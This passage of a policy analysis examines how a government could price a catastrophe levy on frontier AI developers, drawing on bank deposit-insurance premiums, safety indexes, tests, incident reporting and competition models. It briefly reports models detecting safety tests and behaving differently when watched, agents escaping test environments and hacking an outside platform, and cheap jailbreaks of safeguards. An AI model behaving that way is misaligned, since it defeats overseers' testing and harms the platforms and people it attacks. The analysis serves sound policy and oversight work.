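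A law could fix this error by making developers report their compute and letting auditors check it. The changing relationship between compute and capability is harder to account for. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more from the same number of operations. Trout's "effective compute" adjusts for this, but the adjustment may matter more than the count of operations, and developers know far more about it than regulators.

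OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss. This is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. A lower loss usually means a stronger model at that stage. Pachocki proposed it as a basis for voluntary limits for developers, but a levy could use it too.

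Loss does not reflect much of what happens later. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities. Companies also calculate loss on different collections of text, so a regulator could not compare them using their published figures.

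Kaplan wants any limit based on loss to come with other safeguards. One worry, according to Radar Digital, is that developers would respond with more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Savings associations made a similar switch in 1995, when they replaced deposits that the FDIC charged for with borrowing that it didn't.

Even a perfect measure of capability would show only how much harm a model could do, so it belongs in the assessment base. The rate has to come from evidence of how each developer behaves.

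### Safety grades

The best-known attempt to grade that behavior is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas after reviewing evidence on 37 indicators. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F. The table also shows each company's position in the winter 2025 edition, which Fortune (2025) reported.

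| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety grade | Position in winter 2025 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 2 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 3 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 6 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | 5 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | 8 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | 4 | No |
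| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | 7 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded | No |

The overall scores vary widely, but much of the variation comes from areas such as information sharing, where grades range from B+ to D-. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, so it is closest to what a levy would charge for. In that area, six of the nine companies got an F, and the other three were within a third of a letter grade of one another.

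The top three companies kept the same order in both editions. The rank correlation is 0.79 for the eight companies in both editions, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, but only 0.10 for the five companies below the top three. In about seven months, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In 2024, when the index covered six companies, Meta failed and Anthropic had the highest grade, a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

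Some of this movement may be real. A bank's rating can also change quickly, and a levy should respond when a developer gets better or worse. But the institute added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and xAI did not answer the survey, though it had answered earlier ones. It is therefore hard to tell how much xAI's practices worsened and how much it just disclosed less.

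The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering may also raise a company's score, because it is one of the 37 indicators and gives reviewers evidence they would otherwise lack. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it cannot verify their claims. For example, it could not assess how much each company spends on protecting its models from theft. A levy would give companies a stronger motive to give flattering answers.

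Small differences in expert opinion could also change a developer's bill. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 points short of a C+. If all seven experts had graded all six areas, one expert raising one of OpenAI's grades by a full letter would have added 1 ÷ (7 × 6) = 0.024 points, enough for a C+. Fewer experts graded some areas, so a single opinion could count for more.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. Some of the indicators would also be out of place in a levy. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe, and another tracks its positions on AI legislation. The institute campaigns for stricter laws, and a government that used these indicators would be charging companies for their political views.

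Two other ratings of AI developers are not fully independent of the institute's. The nonprofit SaferAI ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and the institute took its indicators for those frameworks from SaferAI. AI Lab Watch, which last had a major update in September 2025, evaluates companies' work on catastrophic risks, and the institute took some of its evidence on research from AI Lab Watch. Any agreement among the three ratings would therefore be partly due to shared material.

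### Tests of safeguards and behavior

Testing every company's model the same way avoids the problem of disclosure. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

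This is good evidence that an outside group can tell some developers apart on one important risk. It also shows why a levy should not depend on a single measure. Google DeepMind ranked third in the safety index and xAI seventh, but it cost little to make either company's model fail this test. The test produces a dollar amount, which is easier to turn into a rate than a letter grade is. But it covers only deliberate misuse, and a model that resists attackers might still cause harm when no one is attacking it.

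*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. Charging their developers would raise a further difficulty, because users can modify the models after assessors have tested them.

Unlike a bank's capital, a model's behavior can change because the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI says that newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a Decoder story listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. Suppose two models behave perfectly in the tests they recognize and as usual in the rest. If the first misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations and recognizes 80 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 2 percent of tests. If the second misbehaves in 5 percent of real situations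 and recognizes 20 percent of tests, it will misbehave in 4 percent of tests. If charges were based on these results, the first model's developer would pay the lower rate even though its model misbehaves twice as often in real situations.

If more capable models are better at recognizing tests, this error will favor the developers whose models could do the most harm. Assessors can try to make tests more realistic or watch how models behave in ordinary use. Otherwise a levy based on test results may become less accurate as models improve.

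### Incident reports

Incidents are the closest AI equivalent of the small bank failures that the FDIC learns from. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) referred to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

Official records may miss such cases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report certain incidents. But when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The state's November recommendations include wider reporting.

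Wider reporting would produce more data, but charging developers for each incident they report would penalize honesty. Suppose two developers each have 20 incidents a year. One finds and reports 18, and the other reports only 6. At $5 million per report, the first pays $90 million and the second $30 million. The second could lower its bill further by monitoring its models less.

A government could reduce this problem by charging much more for incidents that outsiders discover. If a developer pays $5 million for an incident it reports, and an unreported incident has a 20 percent chance of being discovered, the charge for a discovered incident has to exceed $25 million for reporting to cost less on average. The higher charge would have to apply even if the developer did not know about the incident, or developers would still gain by not looking for incidents.

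Incidents also differ greatly in severity, so a levy based only on the number of reports would charge the same for a contained escape during a test as for an attack on a hospital. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, identifies the triage of incident reports as one of the early decisions that will shape California's system.

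It may be better to use most incident reports for learning and not count them when calculating a developer's charge. Trout and colleagues suggest compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for the rest, modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. The government could not use anonymous reports to decide what a particular company owes. But if the reports showed that a certain practice often came before serious incidents, it could charge every developer that used the practice, including those that reported nothing.

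### From a ranking to a price

Of these measures, only expert forecasts are expressed as probabilities, which a fair premium requires, but they are also the least certain. If a developer has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe in a given year, the expected loss is $100 million, while at 1 percent it is $10 billion. Experts could reasonably disagree by this much, and there is no record of losses to check their estimates against.

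Forecasters use both the ordinary average and the geometric mean to combine experts' answers, and the choice can change the charge considerably. If half the experts say 0.01 percent and half say 1 percent, the ordinary average is 0.505 percent and the charge is about $5 billion. The geometric mean, which multiplies the answers and takes a root, is 0.1 percent, and the charge is $1 billion.

Waiting for evidence would take too long. Someone who initially thought the two probabilities equally likely would need 231 years without a catastrophe to favor the lower figure by ten to one. The developer's models would change many times in that period, so the early ones' record would be weak evidence about the later ones. A catastrophe in the first year would favor the higher figure by a hundred to one, but a levy based on that evidence would come too late to prevent it.

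Ranking developers is easier than estimating their absolute risk, because experts who disagree about the level of risk may agree about who is riskier. One expert might put two developers' annual chances of causing a catastrophe at 0.01 and 0.02 percent, and another might put them at 1 and 2 percent, but both think the second developer is twice as risky. Ronn and Verma's estimates for banks had the same property.

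The table applies the same relative risks to both levels, again for a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion.

| Developer | Risk relative to a typical developer | Charge if the typical chance is 0.01% | Charge if the typical chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0.5 | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Typical | 1 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Riskiest | 2 | $200 million | $20 billion |

The riskiest developer pays four times as much as the safest in both columns, but the gap between their bills is $150 million in one column and $15 billion in the other. A developer deciding whether to pay for better safeguards cares about the gap in dollars. The legislature would therefore have to choose the overall level of charges as a matter of policy, because nobody could verify an estimate.

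Current rankings do not provide even relative risks. Anthropic's score on the safety index is eight times Mistral's, but that does not mean Mistral is eight times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The FDIC could convert its nine cells into relative risks because it had counted the failures in each. For AI, a government would have to ask experts to estimate the ratios directly and accept rough answers.

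It would also need to combine practices with capability. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for its 2026 index. Anthropic had the best safety grade and a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system. A careful company with such a model may pose more catastrophic risk than a careless company with a weak one. Multiplying a base set by capability by a rate set by practices would account for both, as the FDIC multiplies a bank's size by a rate based on its risk.

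### Whether charges would converge as they did in banking

Bank rates converged for several reasons, and some of them would affect an AI levy with a handful of payers more than others.

A revenue target would weaken developers' incentive to reduce risk, though it would not necessarily make their charges more similar. Suppose five developers have risk scores of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, and the government must raise $2 billion from them in proportion to their scores. The riskiest pays $800 million. If it halves its score, the total score falls from 10 to 8 and its bill drops to $500 million, a saving of $300 million. With a fixed price of $200 million per point, it would save $400 million. Under the revenue target, its improvement also raises the other four bills, and if all five developers halved their scores, none would save anything. In banking, one bank's improvement has almost no effect on the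 total score.

Limiting charges to avoid bankrupting developers could do more damage. Suppose the government capped charges at $500 million. In the table above, the cap would make no difference at the lower level of risk. At the higher level, all three developers would owe more than the cap, so each would pay $500 million and the differences between their bills would disappear.

According to EconoTimes, Sacks raised a smaller version of this concern when he objected that the cost of complying with the proposed threshold could fall on smaller developers and give better-funded ones an advantage. A charge that grew with capability would ease that problem, but a flat charge for poor practices would make it worse, since several of the companies with the lowest safety grades are far smaller than the leaders.

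If legislators wrote a legal ceiling like the one in the Deposit Insurance Funds Act, they might set a dollar limit that soon went out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled in four months, a rate that implies an eightfold increase each year. Risk may not rise as fast as task length, but Congress took almost ten years to lift the 1996 restriction on bank premiums.

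With so few companies, a government could easily avoid coarse grades, but they could still do harm if it used them for simplicity. In whole letters, the safety index grades three companies C, three D and three F. A levy based on those letters would charge Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same rate. Exact scores would separate them, but the differences might be no larger than the disagreement among reviewers. It would be better to gather more evidence about each company so that the government can justify a finer scale.

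Lobbying is harder to predict. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost some safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. A few wealthy companies can organize more easily than thousands of banks, and each could calculate how much any proposed formula would cost it.

Most banks gained from keeping the zero rate for deposit insurance, but AI developers would not all want the same formula. A developer with good safety grades would gain from a levy that charged its rivals more, while one with poor grades would prefer a flat fee. Companies' positions can also shift. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers may therefore fight mostly over which measures determine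 the charges. That could keep charges different across developers, though the measures chosen may reflect developers' influence as much as risk.

### Close inspection

Because there are so few developers, statistics are nearly useless, but close inspection is practical. Assigning ten full-time assessors to each of the nine companies in the safety index would take 90 people. The same coverage of the 4,238 institutions that the FDIC insures would take more than 42,000.

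Some of this access is already developing. In 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess its capabilities, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. California has passed laws to create a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

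Evaluators inside a company could check claims that the safety index includes without verification. They could also examine records of models' ordinary work, which is less likely to resemble a test. To set a levy, though, evaluators would have to apply the same standards at every company. If each developer chose its own evaluators and decided what they could see, a developer might be charged less only because its evaluators were more lenient.

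Access alone would not guarantee accurate charges, since Signature Bank kept its good rating despite the problems examiners had found. A levy would need a rule that raised a developer's charge within a fixed time after certain findings, unless the developer showed that it had corrected the problem. Evaluators would also need some protection from the companies they assess, particularly if those companies pay them.

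### Insurers with money at stake

Trout argues that insurers would have a stronger reason than officials to estimate the risk well, because they would lose money if they got it wrong. An insurer can also try different methods and change its prices as it learns, without waiting for a legislature. Trout and colleagues expect methods based on past losses to lag behind the technology, so they propose that insurers use scores from performance tests in place of a loss record.

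Putting an insurer's own money at risk could produce better rankings. An insurer that covered all the frontier developers would have good reason to send in engineers, as nuclear insurers do, and to stop using tests that models had learned to recognize. But converting test scores into probabilities requires knowing how often developers with a given score cause disasters, and an insurer does not learn that by risking its own money.

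The most an insurer could lose is also much smaller than the possible harm. With $2 billion of cover, a 0.01 percent annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would cost the insurer an average of $200,000 a year, and a 1 percent chance would cost it $20 million. At the market rates that Trout reports, the premium for that cover would be $120 million to $200 million. The premium has to pay for smaller disasters too, but even at the higher probability, the $1 trillion catastrophe would account for no more than a sixth of it. An insurer could therefore make a good profit without finding out which probability was right.

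Competition might make this worse. Trout acknowledges that insurers in other markets have sometimes charged too little for risk to win customers. This is one reason Trout favors a single insurer, ideally a mutual. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but developers and the government would have no competing quotes to check its prices against.

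## Whether a levy would change what developers spend on safety

Even if a government could sort developers accurately into risk classes, a developer in the riskiest class would still weigh the savings from moving to a better class against the cost of qualifying for it. Recent figures from Anthropic allow a rough estimate of both for one company.

### What developers spend now

Most published figures on safety spending measure computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so this share does not measure its whole safety effort (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

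Estimating safety's compute spending in dollars takes some guesswork. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports from one frontier developer's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. If Anthropic's split is similar and all of that 73 percent went to research, its research compute cost about $7.3 billion for the quarter, and safety's share was about $440 million. This estimate leaves out salaries, and one week in July may not be typical.

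Some targets are much higher than Anthropic's 6 percent. Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligent AI. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither is directly comparable with Anthropic's figure, because OpenAI's pledge covered a fixed stock of compute and Bengio and colleagues' target includes more than catastrophic risk. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead, but its author doubts that the count reflects what matters.

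There is little direct evidence on what makes developers spend more or less on safety. In theory, they have several reasons to spend too little. Trout points out that safety research has high upfront costs and rivals share the benefits. Friedman adds that safety software is easy to copy and therefore hard to profit from. Developers also have large expenses. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about half of it before the end of 2030, and says it needs significant revenue growth to do so.

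### A levy of 1 to 3 percent of revenue

Suppose a levy charged developers in the safest class 1 percent of revenue and those in the riskiest class 3 percent. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It would have owed $170 million for that quarter in the safest class and $510 million in the riskiest. The difference is $340 million a quarter, or $1.36 billion a year.

If a developer could earn the better class by doing more safety research, it would save $340 million a quarter. On the estimate above, that would pay for raising safety's share of research compute from 6 percent to almost 11 percent. Raising it to a third would cost about $2 billion a quarter, six times the saving. The true cost may be higher than the price of the chips. Anthropic says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so any chips it moves to safety work have to come from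 customers or other research.

A delay could cost far more. Six weeks of revenue is about $7.8 billion. If delaying a model by six weeks earned the better class for a year, the delay would pay only if it cost less than $1.36 billion, or about 17 percent of that revenue. In general,

break-even cost = rate difference × 52 × years in the better class × probability of getting it ÷ weeks of delay,

where the cost is a share of revenue during the delay. With steady revenue, the company's size cancels out, so the 17 percent applies equally to a developer a tenth as large. The table changes one assumption at a time.

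| Case | Expected saving | Break-even cost, as a share of revenue during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay, 2-point difference, better class for one year | $1.36 billion | 17% |
| Better class lasts one quarter | $340 million | 4% |
| Better class lasts two years | $2.72 billion | 35% |
| Assessors have a 50 percent chance of registering the improvement | $680 million | 9% |
| Delay lasts twelve weeks | $1.36 billion | 9% |
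| Difference is 10 points instead of 2 | $6.8 billion | 87% |

Whether a delay would cost less than 17 percent depends on how much revenue the new model would have added, since the existing models keep earning while customers wait. If the new model would have added only 10 percent to revenue over those six weeks, the delay would be worth it.

But Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent over the previous quarter, according to Fortune (November 2026). If a six-week delay pushed all future growth back by six weeks, the company would lose about 16 percent of its revenue over the following year to save 2 percent. Even if only half of the lost revenue would have been profit, the delay would cost four times what it saved. If all of it would have been profit, a 2-point discount would pay for a delay of about five days. Assuming that a delay pushes back all growth is extreme, since some growth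 comes from models already on sale. But AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

A levy of this size would therefore encourage cheap precautions more than expensive ones. A developer that could reach the safest class by spending $100 million a year on testing and security would save more than 13 times that amount. If the developer could make a model safe only by waiting, it would probably pay the higher rate.

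The rate gap that Shoukry studied cut savings associations' profits by about a fifth. A charge of 2 percent of revenue would do the same to a company with a 10 percent profit margin, so the sums in this example may be large enough to matter. But Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, according to Fortune, and the extra $340 million would have made the loss 60 percent larger. It is hard to say how much that would matter to a company whose investors are paying for growth, since it has more to gain than a mature bank from accepting worse results today.

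Developers also act for reasons other than money. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no levy rewarded the delay. A levy discount would have paid Anthropic for something it was going to do anyway, and a less cautious rival might have ignored the same offer.

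### What models of competition predict

Developers already have some commercial reasons to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the travel agency bears the cost, so it will pay more for a safer model. This gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even if nobody can sue the supplier.

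The supplier may still invest too little, because it has to share the gains with its customers. In the case where the businesses pay a subscription and also do some safety training themselves,

supplier's investment ÷ investment that maximizes industry profit = φ^(1/(1 − ρ)).

Here φ is the supplier's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its safety training carries over to the businesses' own tasks. If both are 0.5, the supplier does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry.

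In the model, larger penalties for accidents lead businesses to want more safety training, but with diminishing returns. If accident costs are inversely proportional to the amount of training data, a government has to quadruple the penalty to double the training that businesses want. Subsidies also increase safety training, and they raise profits instead of lowering them, but someone has to pay for them.

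Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. A travel agency will pay for a model that is less likely to embarrass its customers, but it has little reason to pay for one that is less likely to help someone start a pandemic. The market therefore gives developers an incentive to prevent everyday mistakes, but a levy would have to supply most of the incentive to prevent catastrophes.

A levy would also have to overcome the fear of losing a race. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who held back on humanoid robots because of the danger, then decided they were coming whether or not he took part. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how this reasoning can make even an enormous danger irrelevant to a developer's decision.

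Suppose two developers are racing for a prize worth $100 billion, and the loser gets nothing. Whoever deploys first has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them D. In billions of dollars, the expected payoffs for one developer are

- deploy first: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × D = 90 − 0.1D
- let the rival deploy first: −0.1D.

The developer suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first, so deploying first is better by $90 billion whatever the value of D. If D is $1 trillion, the developer's expected loss is $10 billion if it deploys first and $100 billion if the rival does. Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

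A flat levy that both developers paid regardless of who deployed first would cancel out in the same way. A charge only on unsafe deployment would affect the decision, but in this example it would have to exceed $90 billion to make waiting worthwhile. Taking an extra 2 percent of the prize would barely change the decision. Tan proposes making the responsible developer liable for up to twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, and sharing the prize so that the developer who comes second loses less. Liability runs into the judgment-proof problem, although Tan argues that the threat of it could still deter developers beforehand.

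The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the loser gets almost nothing. Several developers sell competing models today, so second place is worth something. If it were worth $80 billion in the example, provided no catastrophe occurred, the advantage of going first would shrink from $90 billion to $18 billion. The other assumption is that the danger is the same whoever goes first. If the rival were more careful and had only a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, D would no longer cancel out. If second place were worth nothing, the developer would then do better to let the rival go first once D exceeded $1.8 trillion.

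Other models give more reason for hope. Tan describes a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which developers can settle on safe development if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The developers in that study choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and a levy would probably have more effect at that stage too.

Some of the benefit of extra safety spending depends on its timing. In Gan's reference case, a developer gives 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The chance of a catastrophe during an 18-month period of rapid progress is 75 percent. Moving compute from customers to safety, with more of it early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent and reduces the services customers receive in that period by 11.5 percent. If the chance is 25 percent before compute is moved, it falls to 14 percent.

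Gan took these risks from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not forecasts. But a levy that returned 2 percent of revenue would be a weak incentive to give up 11.5 percent of services. Early safety work also protects against more of the later danger, so a levy whose rates rose slowly over several years could encourage much of the work too late.

### How developers could avoid the charge

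Developers might pass the levy on to customers, but they would still be rewarded for becoming safer. If customers would accept a price 2 percent higher from a developer in the riskiest class, they would probably accept it from the same developer in the safest class, and the developer could keep the money. Competition also makes the extra charge on riskier developers harder to pass on. All developers would owe at least 1 percent and could add that to their prices, but only those in the riskiest class would need to recover another 2 percent. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that passing on the cost can still help, because higher prices reduce demand for a harmful activity. That is a weak defense of a catastrophe levy, since most customers' use of AI is harmless.

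A levy on revenue has a more serious flaw, because a developer could keep a dangerous model inside the company, use it only for research and owe nothing on it. At the developer whose accounts Gan cites, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. The levy would also make research slightly more attractive relative to serving customers. A tax on excess profits, which Faivre and Cen suggest for the risks of large models, would miss even more. Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the quarter, mostly because of an accounting charge, so it would have owed nothing.

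A fee for each training run would cover models that a developer never sells, but it would miss other uses of compute. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research compute spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to other work, including experiments. A levy would need to count a model's use inside the company as well as its training and sales.

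Moving training abroad would be harder to prevent. Faivre and Cen warn that taxes tied to data centers or company profits could push computing or reported profits to countries with lower taxes. A government could instead charge for sales to customers in its own country, wherever the developer trained the model. This would do more to protect revenue than the public, because a catastrophe caused by a model trained abroad could still harm people at home. Developers would have less to gain by moving if other countries had similar levies.

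Thresholds also give companies a reason to avoid crossing them. Suppose developers with more than $10 billion in revenue pay 3 percent on all of it. A company whose revenue rose just past $10 billion would owe about $300 million, so it might split in two. Applying the levy only to revenue above $10 billion would remove this jump, but a company could still pay less by dividing its revenue between subsidiaries unless the law counted them together. Faivre and Cen say thresholds based on technical measures are worse, because companies can relabel a system or change it slightly to stay below the threshold.

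If the developer of an open-weight model earns $100 million from it, a 3 percent levy raises $3 million, however dangerous the model is. Cloud companies that host the model could pay too, but people who run it on their own machines would not. The levy could even push customers toward open-weight models by making closed ones more expensive.

The levy would still have some effect before open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. In that time, safer practices at the leading developers could prevent harm, and defenders could fix some of the flaws the models find. But once a comparable model is free to download, charging the developers of closed models does little about misuse, and governments would need other ways to deal with it.

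Even developers that pay in full may spend on whatever lowers their rate instead of on safety. Faivre and Cen discuss tax reductions for companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that companies might score well without reducing the underlying risk much. Rewarding safety spending directly would have the same problem, because a developer could relabel ordinary research as safety work, and some genuine safety research also makes models more capable.

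Auditors might do better by measuring how much compute goes to making models more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log each computing job with information about its purpose, which auditors could check. They argue that determined cheating could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. In their example, slowing AI development cuts capability research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. If the error is six percentage points, auditors could easily see that change, but they could not measure a safety share like Anthropic's, which is only 6 percent of research compute.

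Another objection is that developers would treat payment as permission. Faivre and Cen consider this especially worrying when money cannot undo the harm, as with unsafe AI development. Suppose a practice adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected cost is $10 billion a year, but a developer in the earlier example could continue it by paying an extra $1.36 billion. That charge would match the expected cost only if the practice added about 0.14 percentage points to the annual chance.

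Without a levy, the developer pays nothing extra for a risky practice, so charging for it is an improvement if regulators do not relax other rules in exchange. The law could state that paying the levy is not a defense against liability and does not authorize any particular conduct. But the government needs the power to forbid practices that are too dangerous to allow at any price a developer could afford.

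### Prices and rules

Bank premiums work alongside examinations, capital requirements and prompt corrective action, and a bank cannot avoid closure by offering to pay a higher premium.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes AI rules with similar purposes. Outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies, much as examiners inspect banks. The government could block risky training, the closest equivalent to closing a failing bank. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would leave some margin for error, as a capital requirement does.

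Getting developers to wait that long through a levy would be expensive. If waiting cost a developer half of its revenue during the delay and earned it a better class for a year, the rates would have to differ by 8 percentage points for a 60-day wait and 12 for a 90-day wait. A rule also applies to every developer in the country at once, though not to competitors abroad. Under a levy, a rival could pay the higher rate and go ahead, which is what a careful developer in Tan's race would fear.

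A levy has an advantage over rules where developers can reduce risk in many ways and know better than the government which is cheapest. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the finished product changes nothing if businesses already meet it, and one that is too strict can drive the AI supplier out of the market. A levy can keep rewarding improvements above the minimum. This suggests using rules to stop the most dangerous practices and a levy to encourage developers to reduce risk more than the rules require.

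Assessors would need to see the relevant evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the extent and limits of voluntary access. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and let them publish their main conclusions, but it redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. A levy authority would need the right to see what a developer keeps from the public, as the FDIC can see confidential bank ratings.

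Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. Anthropic has reasons to favor strict rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency laws are no longer enough, and the company's lead on the safety index suggests that strict rules might cost it less than they cost its rivals. Sacks's objection is strongest for testing requirements that cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, and weaker for the waiting period, which would mainly slow developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

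A revenue-based levy would be easier on small companies, which already know how to file taxes, as Faivre and Cen note. But lobbyists could weaken a levy less visibly than they could a rule, for instance by narrowing its definition of AI revenue.

The levy could also pay for examiners to enforce the rules. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI testing. A levy of 1 percent of revenue would cost Anthropic alone $680 million a year. A small part of that could pay for far more examiners than the center's budget could, even if the government refunded the rest.

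Congress might find it easier to pass the levy than the rules. Tax bills can pass the Senate by simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need more votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage of taxation. But it could also mean that Congress charges developers for taking risks before anyone has the power to stop the worst ones.
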